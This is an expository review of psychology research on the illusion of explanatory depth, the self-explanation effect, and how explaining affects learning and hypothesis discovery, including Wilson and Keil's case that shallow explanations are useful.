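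Meyers's thesis concludes that trying to explain something makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of it, and for a while also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. As evidence for the first effect, the thesis reports an analysis that used ChatGPT to grade the explanations. People whose explanations fell furthest short of their initial ratings of their own understanding also lowered those ratings the most, but only for the things they had explained. Some of this correlation could come from random error in the first rating, which goes into both measures. Someone who carelessly circles a 6 instead of a 4 will seem more overconfident, and will probably also show a bigger drop when they later rate themselves more carefully.

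### Memory load and regression to the mean

If the first rating is a quick impression, preventing people from thinking carefully should make it less accurate. Gaviria and Corredor tested this with 255 college students, who rated their understanding of events in their country's history. Some students made their first ratings under time pressure while remembering dot patterns and a set of syllables. The researchers also varied how socially desirable it was to know about each event, because in their earlier work people had overestimated their understanding more when a topic seemed like one they should know.

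Neither the extra load nor the social desirability of the topic had a direct effect on the illusion. In unplanned analyses, Gaviria and Corredor found that students under a heavier load did worse on the memory tasks, and that students who did worse on these tasks showed a larger illusion. Students who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking showed a smaller illusion. These results fit the idea that careful thought improves the first rating, but they are weak evidence for it, because a student who made little effort could easily have done badly on the memory tasks and also rated their understanding carelessly.

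Ratings may also fall because of regression to the mean. Suppose someone's considered opinion of their understanding is always 4, but each time they rate it they are equally likely to say 3, 4 or 5. If a researcher selects only the occasions when the first rating was 5, the second rating will average 4, and the person will seem to have lost confidence even though they haven't. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that the people who perform worst at a task overestimate themselves the most. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) attributes part of this effect to regression to the mean, though how much is debated.

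Regression is less of a threat to the basic illusion of explanatory depth, because researchers don't usually choose the things people will explain for their high first ratings. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, for instance, chose the zipper and the air pump beforehand, and Meyers and colleagues assigned the devices at random. Without such selection, chance errors raise some ratings and lower others, so the average should stay about the same. Regression becomes a serious problem when researchers ask who has the largest illusion, because the highest first ratings tend to drop the most by chance alone. A separate problem is that people tend to give a higher answer the first time they are asked. This lowers the whole group's average on the second rating, and only a comparison group can reveal it.

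### How much people actually know

The standard procedure compares a person's rating of their own understanding with a later rating of the same thing. If the two differ, at least one must be wrong, unless the person has changed their mind about what the question means. But the difference is a poor measure of how much the person knows. An engineer who lowers their rating from 7 to 5 may still understand helicopters very well, and someone who gives themselves a 2 both times shows no illusion but may know almost nothing. The second rating also isn't necessarily more accurate. Wilson and Keil's athletes understood moves that they couldn't explain, and someone who struggles to describe a zipper in writing might be able to repair one.

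To find out how much people understand, researchers have to test them. Zemla and Corral describe a study by Lawson in which most people, including many experts, couldn't accurately draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. In an older study by Nickerson and Adams, fewer than half of the participants could pick out the real US penny from fifteen drawings. These results are better evidence of shallow knowledge than any change in how people rate their own understanding, because a drawing of a bicycle that wouldn't work is wrong no matter how confident the person who drew it was. They also suggest that people can use a thing every day without learning much about how its parts fit together.

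Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, compared how much physics students believed they had understood from an explanatory video with an objective measure of what they knew. In a study with 244 students, those who then applied the video's content to new situations overestimated their understanding less than those who only watched it (*d* = 0.69). A second study, with 175 students, found that easier tasks, which only required students to remember the video, worked about as well in the long term as these demanding ones. Students who knew less physics beforehand were more prone to overestimate their understanding.

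Whether shallow understanding harms people is a separate question. Zemla and Corral note that a person doesn't need a complete understanding of a bicycle to ride it, notice that the chain is loose or look up how to fix it. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that ordinary people may manage well enough even though their explanations are coarse and full of gaps. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer are more worried, because a student who thinks they have understood a topic may stop studying too soon or pay less attention to further teaching. Both views are plausible, and the harm probably depends on whether the person will need the missing detail.

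### Explaining political policies

An exaggerated sense of understanding could matter for political opinions. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked Americans about policies such as a national flat tax and merit-based pay for teachers. People rated how well they understood the policies and how strongly they supported or opposed them. Then they explained in detail how some of the policies would work, and gave both ratings again.

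After people explained how a policy would work, their ratings of their understanding fell and their positions became more moderate. Neither happened when people listed reasons for their opinions. A person can say that a flat tax would be fair without having any idea how it would affect government revenue, so listing reasons may never reveal a gap in understanding. The people who listed reasons also rated their understanding twice, which makes it harder to attribute the drop in ratings to repeating the question. In a last experiment, people who had explained a policy were less willing to donate to a relevant political group.

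The lower ratings of understanding have replicated, but the moderation of people's positions has replicated less well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three close replications, each with more than 300 participants. They preregistered the studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data. People again reported understanding the policies less after explaining them. But their positions did not become reliably less extreme, and explaining did not make them less inclined to favour their own political side.

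Sloman, one of the original researchers, and Vives argued in 2022 that the result depends on the issue. They proposed that explaining a policy can moderate people's views when they support or oppose it because of its consequences, but not when their position rests on a value they refuse to trade off against anything else. For example, someone who thinks a tax will create jobs has a reason to be less sure when they can't say how, while someone who thinks the tax is theft has no such reason. The proposal is sensible, but researchers developed it to explain conflicting results, and it needs more independent tests.

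The drop in people's ratings of their understanding may not be specific to the policy they explain, either. Meyers and colleagues describe unpublished experiments by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining a flat tax also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood merit-based pay for teachers. In earlier work, Meyers and colleagues told people what either economists or the public thought about an economic issue. People who had first tried and failed to explain something changed their opinions more in response to the economists than to the public. This happened even when they had tried to explain how a helicopter takes flight. Feeling ignorant may therefore make people more willing to listen to experts, even if it doesn't moderate their views when they hear nothing new.

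### Searching the internet

Explaining lowers people's opinion of their understanding, and looking up explanations seems to raise it. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on this. In the basic design, one group searched the internet for answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while another group considered the same questions without searching. Both groups then rated how well they could explain the answers to questions on unrelated topics, and the people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

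The searchers could not have learned the answers to the later questions from their searches, because the topics were different. Fisher and colleagues also gave the other group the same text to read, which ruled out better reading material as the cause. Searching raised people's ratings even when it turned up no answer. When participants chose among pictures of brains to show how active their own would be while they answered the later questions, the searchers chose more active ones. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge in their own heads.

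Other researchers have since replicated the main result. In *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) found across four experiments that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. They also showed that the pictures on web pages did not cause this difference. In *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own*, Ward (2021) found a similar effect for facts, in that people who had used Google to answer general knowledge questions expected to do better on a later test without it.

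The cause is less certain than the effect. Finding several answers online might make people feel generally capable, much as failing to explain a zipper makes them feel generally ignorant, without leading them to mistake information on the internet for their own knowledge. The results from unsuccessful searches count against this, but people may feel competent simply because they know how to search. Other studies suggest that people have trouble separating what they know from what is available to them. Zemla and Corral describe research in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked.

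*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the same thing may happen with answers people can easily get from an AI system. It also predicts that the illusion will grow as such answers become easier to get, particularly if people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source.

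## Experiments on what explaining does to learning and discovery

People rate their own understanding lower after failing to explain how a zipper works, but the attempt may still teach them something. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as learning, because proposing a hypothesis, testing it and being right are separate achievements. A mechanic who hears a rattle might suggest that a bracket is loose, test the idea by tightening the bracket and driving the car again, and turn out to be right. Explaining could help with one of these achievements and have no effect on the others, or even hinder them.

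### The self-explanation effect

Students often learn more from a text or a worked problem if they explain it to themselves as they go, which psychologists call the self-explanation effect. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) reviews the first evidence, which came from a 1989 study of eight college students. The students studied three worked examples from a physics textbook and said aloud whatever they understood. The four who later did best on the chapter's problems got 82% and had produced about 15 explanations per example, while the other four got 46% and had produced about three. But good students may explain more anyway, so this study couldn't show that explaining caused the learning.

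Chi and colleagues tested this by giving 24 eighth-graders a passage of 101 sentences about the human circulatory system. Fourteen students explained each sentence after reading it, and the other ten read the passage twice. The researchers counted a remark as a self-explanation only if it went beyond the text. For example, after reading that a wall called the septum divides the heart in two and that each side pumps blood to a different place, one student added that the septum keeps the blood from getting mixed up.

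Test scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and by 22 points among those who reread. On the harder questions, which required students to infer things the passage didn't state, those who explained gained 22.6 points and those who reread gained 12.5. One of these questions was why a hole in the septum would make the body distribute oxygen less efficiently. Students could look back at the passage during the test, so their scores reflect what they could work out as well as what they remembered.

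Explaining may not have been the only cause of the difference between the groups. The researchers had meant both groups to spend about the same time on the passage, but the explainers took just over two hours on average and the rereaders just over one. The explainers also had help that the rereaders did not. The experimenter asked them at 22 places in the passage what a part of the circulatory system was for, and sometimes asked them to clarify vague remarks.

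The students' explanations were often wrong, as Lombrozo points out, yet the explainers did better than the rereaders. Chi and colleagues suggest that putting a mistaken assumption into words makes it easier to recognise and correct. For instance, a student who says that blood passes through the septum has made a definite claim that a later sentence can contradict. This only works if correct information is available, and these students had an accurate textbook passage in front of them.

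The most comprehensive meta-analysis, by Bisra and colleagues (2018), combined 64 studies of about 5,900 learners and found that prompting students to explain improved their results by 0.55 standard deviations on average. Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a group at the Technical University of Munich that reviews education research, calculates that this means slightly more than 70% of the prompted students did better than the average student in the comparison groups. The newsletter article *Self-Explanation* reports that the effect remained when the researchers controlled for time spent on the task, which was the main weakness of the circulatory system study.

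The size of the benefit depends on what the prompt asks for. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports an average effect of 0.87 in 13 studies that asked students to conceptualise the material, and 0.42 in 20 studies that asked them to justify something. In three studies that asked students to explain their own planning or performance, the average effect was 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero.

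Some of the benefit may come from simply having to do something with the material, since many of the comparison groups received no prompt. TUM's *Effective Scaffolding Through Prompts in Digital Learning* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Thomann and Deutscher of 68 experiments on prompts of all kinds, including short hints and questions. The average effect was 0.39. The two meta-analyses cover different studies, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.39 is only a rough guide to what explaining adds.

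Explaining may do little to help people learn plain facts. *No Causal Self-Explanation Effect for Factual Knowledge* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 208 participants, compared explaining invented facts with rereading them, and tested participants immediately and two weeks later. It found no effect of explaining. Learners have little to work out in an arbitrary fact, whereas the harder questions about the heart required working things out.

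Classroom tests like these measure whether students reach a right answer that was already in the material or followed from it, so they provide little evidence about whether explaining helps people discover something that nobody has told them.

### A hidden rule about robots

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested discovery with pictures of eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three glorps had square bodies and three drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six of the eight robots correctly. No two robots had feet of the same shape, but the glorps' feet were all pointy and the drents' were all flat. This rule was harder to spot but sorted all eight correctly.

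Some participants had to explain why a robot might be a glorp or a drent, and nobody told them whether their explanations were right. The others described the robots, said aloud whatever they were thinking, or studied the pictures however they liked. Afterwards everyone sorted new robots and said how they thought glorps and drents differed. The table shows how many people in each group reported the foot rule.

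| Experiment | What the comparison group did | Found the foot rule after explaining | Found it in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Described each robot | 26 of 75 (35%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| 2 | Thought aloud | 48 of 120 (40%) | 16 of 120 (13%) |
| 3 | Studied freely | 17 of 60 (28%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |

Explaining made people two to four times as likely to find the rule, although most explainers still missed it. Many people in the comparison groups gave a rule based on body shape instead. In the first experiment, 40 of the 75 describers did so, compared with 14 of the explainers.

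The describers mentioned the feet more often than the explainers did, so they did not fail because they overlooked them. Describers tended to name the exact shape, such as a triangle, while explainers more often used words that cover several shapes, such as "pointy". Explainers also used more general words for the robots' colours, even though colour had nothing to do with the categories.

People told to explain might have guessed from the instruction that there was a rule to find. To guard against this, Williams and Lombrozo told everyone in the second and third experiments that they would later have to sort robots. In the third experiment they also asked how likely it was that a single feature separated all the glorps from all the drents. The explainers' average answer was 38% and the other group's was 42%, so the explainers were no more convinced than the other group that a perfect rule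 existed.

Williams and Lombrozo propose that explaining makes people look for a broad pattern that the case fits. Someone who says Bob has a cold because he caught a germ is treating the cold as an instance of the general pattern that germs make people ill. Similarly, someone who has to explain why a robot is a glorp needs a pattern that covers the other glorps too, and body shape fits all but one of them. If Williams and Lombrozo are right, the preference for broad explanations affects what people look for, as well as which of two finished explanations they choose.

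Noticing an exception was not enough to make people look further. In Williams and Lombrozo's second experiment, some participants thought aloud about the two robots that broke the body rule. Of the 25 who left usable records of what they noticed, 16 knew that the body rule had exceptions. Only 8 of the 60 people in that group found the foot rule. Of the 60 people who had to explain the same two robots, 26 found it. But so did 22 of the 60 who explained robots that fitted the body rule, so it is unclear how much explaining the exceptions added.

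In the first experiment, however, explainers were worse than describers at recognising most of the robots they had studied. The difference was clearest among people who had found neither rule, so it was not caused by explainers finding the foot rule and then ignoring everything else. The later experiments showed no reliable difference in memory.

### Thinking of a rule and judging it

People who explain might find a rule because they are more likely to think of it, or because they are better at recognising a good rule once they have thought of it. Brockbank and Walker (2022) tested these possibilities separately in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*. They showed 86 students eight fishing lures, each made of two stacked shapes, and told them which ones had caught a fish. The successful lures all had a pointy shape at the bottom. Half the students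 explained each result, and half described each lure.

When the researchers asked for the best rule, 51% of the explainers and 19% of the describers gave a correct one. Next, all the students rated six ready-made rules, with the evidence in view. Both groups rated the correct rule near the top of the scale. The explainers rated it slightly higher according to one statistical test but not another, so Brockbank and Walker ran a second experiment in which 164 students went straight to rating the rules. On a scale up to 100, the explainers rated the correct rule 81 on average and the describers 85, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

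Explaining therefore helped people think of the rule, but those who had only described the lures recognised it just as readily when they saw it. Judging the rules was fairly easy because all the evidence was on the screen. Brockbank and Walker note that explaining may matter more when judging is hard. In an earlier study by Williams and colleagues, explaining helped people with difficult statistics problems even after they had learned the correct procedure.

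Many of the students' explanations went far beyond the evidence. One student wrote that a lure worked because it looked like food and had a smell that fish like, although nobody had mentioned smell. Explainers still did better overall, and among them, those who used a larger share of general terms, such as "pointy" instead of "triangle", were more likely to find the rule. Nearly all of the explainers used some general terms or suggested some mechanism, so Brockbank and Walker could not tell whether explaining would help someone whose explanations were poor throughout.

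The robot and lure experiments both measured whether people proposed a hypothesis. They also measured whether people were right, but only in tasks where the researchers had built in a broad rule with no exceptions, so people who searched for such a rule had one to find.

### Patterns with exceptions

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested what happens when no such rule exists. They asked 240 people to sort ten vehicles into two invented categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had a unique colour and one feature that suggested a climate, such as heavy insulation or use on safaris. For half of the participants, every Dax suited the cold and every Kez suited the heat. For the other half, two vehicles broke this pattern, and these exceptions changed from round to round. This second group could sort every vehicle correctly only by memorising its colour, such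 as that the blue one was a Dax. Participants stopped after a perfect round or after 15 rounds.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never completed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could be due to chance. In both cases, explainers learned more about the features related to climate and less about the colours.

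In the second experiment, 164 participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted this, either perfectly or with two exceptions, and every individual also had a name and a photograph to memorise. Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns were perfect. When they had exceptions, explainers made more mistakes, particularly about the individuals who broke a pattern. They were still making more mistakes about those individuals in the fifth and last round. The comparison group expected to explain everyone's behaviour later, so believing that an explanation existed can't by itself account for the difference.

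This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the robot results were. If explaining only made people pay more attention or try harder, it should have helped them learn the exceptions too. Instead, people who explained seem to have kept searching for a broad pattern, or kept applying one, after repeated evidence that it failed.

Overgeneralising can still be useful. Someone who had to classify an eleventh vehicle in a new colour would do better with a climate rule that works eight times out of ten than with ten memorised colours. Williams and colleagues accept that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy. They worry more about people explaining a single unusual or chance event. They suggest that this may contribute to stereotypes, superstitions and conspiracy theories, which goes well beyond what their experiments tested.

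English grammar is a real-world subject with many exceptions. Wylie and colleagues found that adults learning English as a second language could state grammar rules better after explaining correct examples, but were no better at applying them.

### Children's explanations and experiments

Explaining something seems to help children learn how it works but leave them remembering less about its other details. In *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, Lombrozo describes a study in which she and Legare showed preschoolers a toy with coloured gears that connected a crank to a fan. Children who explained the toy learned more about what made it work, such as the size and shape of the gears. Children who only observed it remembered more about irrelevant details, such as the gears' colours.

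Explaining can also prepare children to think about causes they can't see. In another experiment that Lombrozo reviews, children aged three to five watched an experimenter put three blocks on a machine. Two of the blocks activated it. Half of the children explained why each block did or didn't work, and half only reported whether it did. The experimenter then revealed that one of the working blocks had a part hidden inside it, and asked which other block had the same part. Children who had explained were more likely than those who had only reported to choose the other working block, rather than the block that hadn't worked but looked identical to the one with the revealed part.

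Legare and colleagues told preschoolers about a character who had to choose between two drinks, one of which was contaminated with something like a leaf. The children took the contamination into account more often when they explained the character's choice than when they predicted it. Some mentioned germs or "yucky stuff", which they had not mentioned when predicting. Explaining may have prompted them to think of a hidden cause, but it was also the easier task. A child who already knows which drink the character avoided has a strong clue about what was wrong with it.

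Children may learn especially well from explaining results that contradict their beliefs. Most three-year-olds expect a bear to look for a toy where it is now, even if someone moved it while the bear was asleep. In a study by Amsterlaw and Wellman, which Lombrozo describes, one group of children worked through 24 such problems in 12 sessions over several weeks. After hearing where the bear really looked, they explained why. A comparison group had the same number of problems and answers but explained only half of the answers. The children who explained every answer did better on a later test, and only they solved a new kind of problem. Some of the benefit may have come from spreading out the practice, because they also had more sessions.

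People can explain a surprising result without checking whether their explanation is true. Brockbank and Walker cite a 2012 study by Legare as evidence that explaining can encourage children to explore in ways aimed at forming new hypotheses, particularly when the evidence against their existing belief is strong. Children who explore can produce new evidence, so this comes closer to testing than the robot and lure experiments, in which adults could only interpret what the researchers had shown them. But exploring may not be a good test. A child who suspects that a block failed because it was upside down learns little by turning it over and moving it to another machine at the same time.

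Explaining can also make people worse at using evidence. In an experiment by Kuhn and Katz, middle-school students predicted the outcomes of a scientific task, and some had to explain why they thought each factor would or wouldn't matter. Many of the predictions they explained were wrong. The students who had explained were later more likely than the others to defend causal claims by describing how the cause might work, and to ignore evidence about whether the cause and effect occurred together.

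What people explain may matter more than how well they explain it. Siegler asked five-year-olds to try to solve problems. He then asked some of them to explain the correct answers, and others to explain their own answers before finding out whether they were right. The children who explained the correct answers later solved substantially more new problems, but those who explained their own answers did no better than children who had explained nothing.

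## The argument that shallow explanations are useful

The fishing lure experiments suggest that an explanation can help the person who gives it even when it is thin or partly wrong. Wilson and Keil made a broader claim in 1998, arguing that everyday explanations are usually shallow and that people get along well with them. Keil later extended the idea to folk science, which is the understanding of nature and technology that people pick up without formal teaching. Together, their work supports an argument that goes like this:

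1. The world contains far more causal detail than any one person could learn.
2. A coarse sketch of how something works is enough for noticing what matters, making sense of events, proposing possible causes and choosing the right expert.
3. People can usually get the missing detail from someone or somewhere else when they need it.
4. Therefore, a shallow explanation is often worth having, even for someone who never deepens it.

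Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. Wilson and Keil point out that someone can know exactly how an electric blender's gears and blades work and still have little idea how electromagnetism turns the motor, or what happens to the chemical bonds in a carrot when the blade cuts it. The second and third premises are more doubtful. The conclusion is modest, because it only compares a shallow explanation with no explanation. To show that people are right to stop where they do, one would also have to show that a deeper explanation would take more effort than it was worth to them.

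### Explanations as lenses

Wilson and Keil's comparison of explanations to glasses shows why people explain things they could never have predicted. A swordfishing crew may have no idea what price their catch will fetch, but if the price collapses, they can easily explain that another large boat reached port first with a huge cargo. Wilson and Keil think explanation is often most powerful where prediction is weakest, because outcomes like this depend on details that nobody could measure in time.

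Wilson and Keil suggest that explanations improve prediction mostly over very short periods, and that their larger benefit is to help people see and remember how later events unfold. They give the example of a hockey fan who takes a friend to the friend's first game. The fan can't predict the next few minutes of play much better than the friend can, but understands far better what has just happened and what it meant.

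The comparison illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. A person with new glasses can check them by walking up to a sign, but relatives who explain why Uncle Jack took offence at the wedding usually can't check their explanation. They could have explained his delight just as easily. If an explanation fits both outcomes equally well, seeing one of them is no reason to believe the explanation. The hockey fan is in a better position, because there are always new games to check explanations against and other fans are quick to object.

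Keil borrows another comparison from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. The London subway map badly distorts distances but shows the order of stations correctly, which is what passengers need. Someone who used it to plan a walk could go badly wrong. A simplified explanation may likewise be accurate enough for one use and misleading for another.

### What a sketch contains

Wilson and Keil think people get by with rough expectations about what sort of explanation suits what sort of thing. They call these expectations modes of construal and describe four kinds:

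- **Which properties matter.** Colour usually matters more for natural things than for manufactured ones. A red tyre is still a tyre, but a red bird that otherwise looks like a seagull may not be a seagull.
- **What a thing tends to do.** People expect any explanation involving gold to fit the way gold behaves, even if they have no idea why it behaves that way.
- **What sort of cause is at work.** Intentions help explain what people do but not why earthquakes happen.
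- **How the causes are arranged.** In a simple machine, one part usually moves the next. In other things, many causes act at once.

Someone with these expectations can dismiss whole classes of explanation without knowing any mechanism. Keil suggests in *Running on Empty?* that these expectations may come from an interest in mechanisms. He proposes that children and adults with this interest build up a sense of broader causal patterns, even though they know very little about the mechanisms themselves.

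A sketch can also be a functional explanation. For example, a parent might tell a preschooler that the print key tells the computer to send the words on the screen to the printer. Wilson and Keil say people can use such explanations to make predictions, find faults and judge more detailed explanations. If nothing prints, even the parent's explanation suggests checking whether the computer is connected to the printer.

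The claims about intuition and new hypotheses vary in strength. Wilson and Keil say only that modes of construal may drive most lay intuitions, and scientists' intuitions as well. Keil considers folk science workable to the extent that it lets people act more effectively and test and justify hypotheses. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, which Keil wrote with Richard Shiffrin and Stephen Stigler, is the most explicit about research, giving the example of a scientist who believes that people forget because they suppress unwanted memories. This belief is shallow and possibly wrong, but it may still lead to useful studies.

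The experiments on robots and fishing lures provide some direct support for the link between explaining and forming new hypotheses. But they only compared explaining with not explaining, so they can't show how deep an explanation must be to help a person have good ideas.

### Knowing who knows what

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that people can talk about water without knowing its chemistry because experts know it for them. Wilson and Keil apply the same idea to explanation and call it the division of cognitive labour. Most people can say a little about why a car starts, and they rely on mechanics and engineers to know the rest. Scientists do this too. A researcher who studies how cells move may depend on an expert in fluorescence microscopy, who depends on experts in optics and the chemistry of fluorescent dyes.

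For this to work, people need some idea of who knows what. *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* proposes that people's minds contain pointers to possible sources of knowledge, and that other people hold far more of what we think we know than we realise. A list of job titles wouldn't be enough, because someone with a new problem would still have to work out which job it belongs to.

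Even preschoolers can do this to some extent. In research at Keil's laboratory, children heard that Bill knew all about why magnets stick together and John knew all about why a china lamp breaks when it falls. They were then asked who would know more about why television screens go fuzzy in thunderstorms. The children tended to group electricity with magnetism, although they almost certainly knew nothing about how either worked. Keil and colleagues followed this up with seven studies in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2008). Keil also reports that children learn to make subtler distinctions between fields during elementary school.

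Keil's 2010 paper tested whether children can tell which topics could have experts at all. In one study, 77 children and 26 adults rated how likely it was that experts existed on narrow topics. Half the topics were sensible, such as dogs that can live in very cold places, and half were arbitrary, such as dogs named Fido or cameras bought on Thursdays. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

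| Group | Living things, sensible | Living things, arbitrary | Manufactured things, sensible | Manufactured things, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 2.49 | 2.48 | 2.77 | 2.08 |
| Second grade | 3.12 | 1.66 | 2.68 | 1.51 |
| Fourth grade | 3.37 | 1.52 | 3.14 | 1.35 |
| Adults | 3.56 | 1.36 | 3.60 | 1.31 |

Kindergartners could tell the difference for manufactured things but not for living things, and second graders could do so for both. The older children were also much better at saying why a topic was arbitrary. One second grader doubted that there were experts on trees cut down that morning because "they are just plain old trees". Second graders gave a reason like this in 42 of their 88 recorded answers about arbitrary topics, compared with 2 of 56 for kindergartners.

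The younger children did only slightly better when Keil simplified the task by asking which of two people they would go to for help. In another study, 91 children chose between two supposed experts on an unfamiliar tool or living thing. One expert stressed its colour, markings and number of parts, and the other stressed its size, shape and strength. Even kindergartners judged the experts differently for tools than for living things. For tools, they favoured the expert who talked about size, shape and strength. For living things, their choices were more evenly split, which might mean that they valued both kinds of property or were guessing.

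These results are good evidence that people develop a sense of where expertise lies long before they know much science, but weaker evidence that they can find a reliable expert. People are unlikely to consult a specialist in an arbitrary category, such as cameras bought on Thursdays. It is harder to choose between two doctors who both talk about the right things, and people then have to rely on other signs, such as whether someone has been right before. Keil notes that young children also trust people who tend to agree with the group, which he admits is not always wise.

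The studies also leave open how much explanations contribute. Keil observes that children often had firm views about which topics could have experts but could say almost nothing about why. The second premise may therefore be true of people's unspoken sense of causal patterns but not of the explanations they give when asked.

### Two other possible reasons for shallowness

Wilson and Keil attribute shallow explanations to missing knowledge and reject two other possible causes. If either were the main cause, people would know much more than they say, and their shallow explanations would be a poor guide to how little detail they can get by with.

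The first is conversational brevity. People usually avoid telling a listener more than the listener wants to know, so they might leave out details they know. Wilson and Keil reply that people's explanations are also shallow when they think something through alone. They had little evidence for this in 1998, but there is much better evidence now. In the standard experiment on the illusion of explanatory depth, researchers ask for every step, and people still leave out essential parts. People also fail to pick out a correct drawing of a bicycle, which requires no conversation. Politeness and impatience no doubt shorten many everyday explanations, but they can't explain these failures.

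The second is limited processing, which would mean that people have the detailed knowledge but can't retrieve it or keep it all in mind at once. Wilson and Keil give three reasons for doubting this, but those reasons have held up less well.

They first point out that explanations are shallow in ordinary life as well as in demanding experiments. This is weak evidence, because people are often distracted or short of time in ordinary life too. They also say that only learning a theory of the subject seems to fix the shallowness. This is stronger evidence, because people who already had the knowledge should need only time and a few reminders. But learning a theory could also help with processing, since it organises many facts into a few that are easier to keep in mind.

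Wilson and Keil's last reason is that people have always been able to remember long stories with complicated plots, so they should be able to remember how a toilet works. Wilson and Keil saw no sign that explanations make different demands from stories. Rozenblit and Keil later found that people overrate their knowledge of devices more than their knowledge of film plots, which suggests that explanations and stories do differ in some way.

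Gaviria and Corredor found that students who did worse on memory tasks overrated their understanding more. Processing limits may therefore also play a role, although this finding concerns how people rate their understanding rather than how much they know. The most reasonable view now is that missing knowledge explains most of the shallowness, and that limited memory and attention help explain why people never acquire the knowledge and don't notice that it is missing. Wilson and Keil's own argument depends on some limit of this kind, because its first premise is that nobody could learn all the detail.

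### Understanding as improvisation

Wilson and Keil think people have rough sketches rather than detailed theories. Myers and Chater (2026), in *Is the "Theory-theory" of Understanding a Mistake?*, go further and deny that understanding consists of inner theories of any kind. They think people understand something when they can improvise suitable responses to the situation they face. On this view, one person understands chemistry better than another if they can keep answering probing questions for longer and cope better with unfamiliar cases, including in the laboratory.

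Myers and Chater accept that theories exist, but they regard a scientific theory as a public object, like a map or a computer program, that people build and consult. Physicists can use equations to work out consequences that none of them could have foreseen, but that doesn't mean they have anything as orderly as the equations in their heads. Myers and Chater think this distinction explains why people's intuitions contain so many gaps and contradictions. Keil gives the example of a child who is certain that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins can't fly.

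They also draw a comparison with AI. Early researchers tried to build intelligent programs out of explicit rules and theories, but the programs worked only in narrow settings. Current systems learn from huge numbers of examples and are far more flexible. This is good evidence that a system can be competent without being given an explicit theory. It doesn't rule out that such systems develop something like a theory during training, or that people have theories.

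Keil's position is close to Myers and Chater's. He thinks adults who are asked to explain how the body turns food into movement have usually never tried before, so they piece together what they know about chewing, nutrition and muscles as they go. But he also thinks stable, very general expectations guide them. His studies of expertise fit this, because older children gave similar answers about many odd topics they had probably never considered. Myers and Chater could reply that the children had simply learned to respond in similar ways to similar questions. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as a theory.

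Asking the same person about the same device on different days and in different ways could help researchers distinguish the two views. The main points should stay much the same if people consult a stored sketch, but the answers should vary more with the wording and the situation if people improvise. Myers and Chater's short commentary reports no such experiment.

The argument that shallow explanations are useful is compatible with either view. Myers and Chater agree with its conclusion, since they think shallowness allows people to cope with a world too complex for anyone to have a theory of it. But if they are right, a single written explanation is a poor measure of what someone understands, because it is only one response to one question, and how well the person answers the next ten questions would be a better measure.

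### A useful guess can still be wrong

A sketch can be useful for proposing causes even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a car's rattle has 20 equally likely possible causes, and a mechanic checks them one at a time in random order. Finding the right one takes 10.5 checks on average. Now suppose the mechanic uses a sketch to pick five causes to try first. If the right cause is among the five, finding it takes 3 checks on average. If it isn't, finding it takes 13 on average, because the mechanic checks five wrong causes first and then needs about 8 more checks.

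If the sketch picks out the right group 40% of the time, the average is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 13, or 9 checks, so the mechanic saves time even though the sketch is wrong in most cases. Any sketch that is right more than 25% of the time will save time, because that is how often five causes chosen at random would include the right one. But the sketch is useful only because the mechanic checks, since a mechanic who trusted it enough to rule out the other 15 causes would be mistaken 60% of the time.

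Lombrozo notes that explaining something can greatly change how probable people think a causal claim is, even though explaining adds no new observations. A plausible idea can even be the opposite of the truth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of getting rid of nuclear waste by letting it fall into the sun. This sounds easy because the sun's gravity is so strong, but sending the waste out of the solar system is far easier. The belief about suppressed memories could also do harm if a therapist acted on it and treated adults for childhood events that never happened.

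### When an explanation ends the search

A worse problem for the argument is that people who have a satisfying explanation may stop looking for a better one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* discusses a possible correlation between boys' aggression at school and the hours they spend playing violent video games. Because it is easy to imagine how the games could cause the aggression, a researcher might not consider other explanations, such as that parents who limit their children's playing time may also do more to teach them self-control. The experiments with exceptions also suggest this problem, since people who explained kept looking for or applying a broad pattern after it had repeatedly failed.

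Some explanations seem especially likely to end a search because they do little more than name the phenomenon. Hommel (2019), in *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, complains that most supposed mechanisms in these fields just place the phenomenon in a broader category that is no better understood, describe when it tends to occur, or link it to activity in some part of the brain. A reader who mistakes one of these for a mechanism has no reason to ask what the parts are and how they work together.

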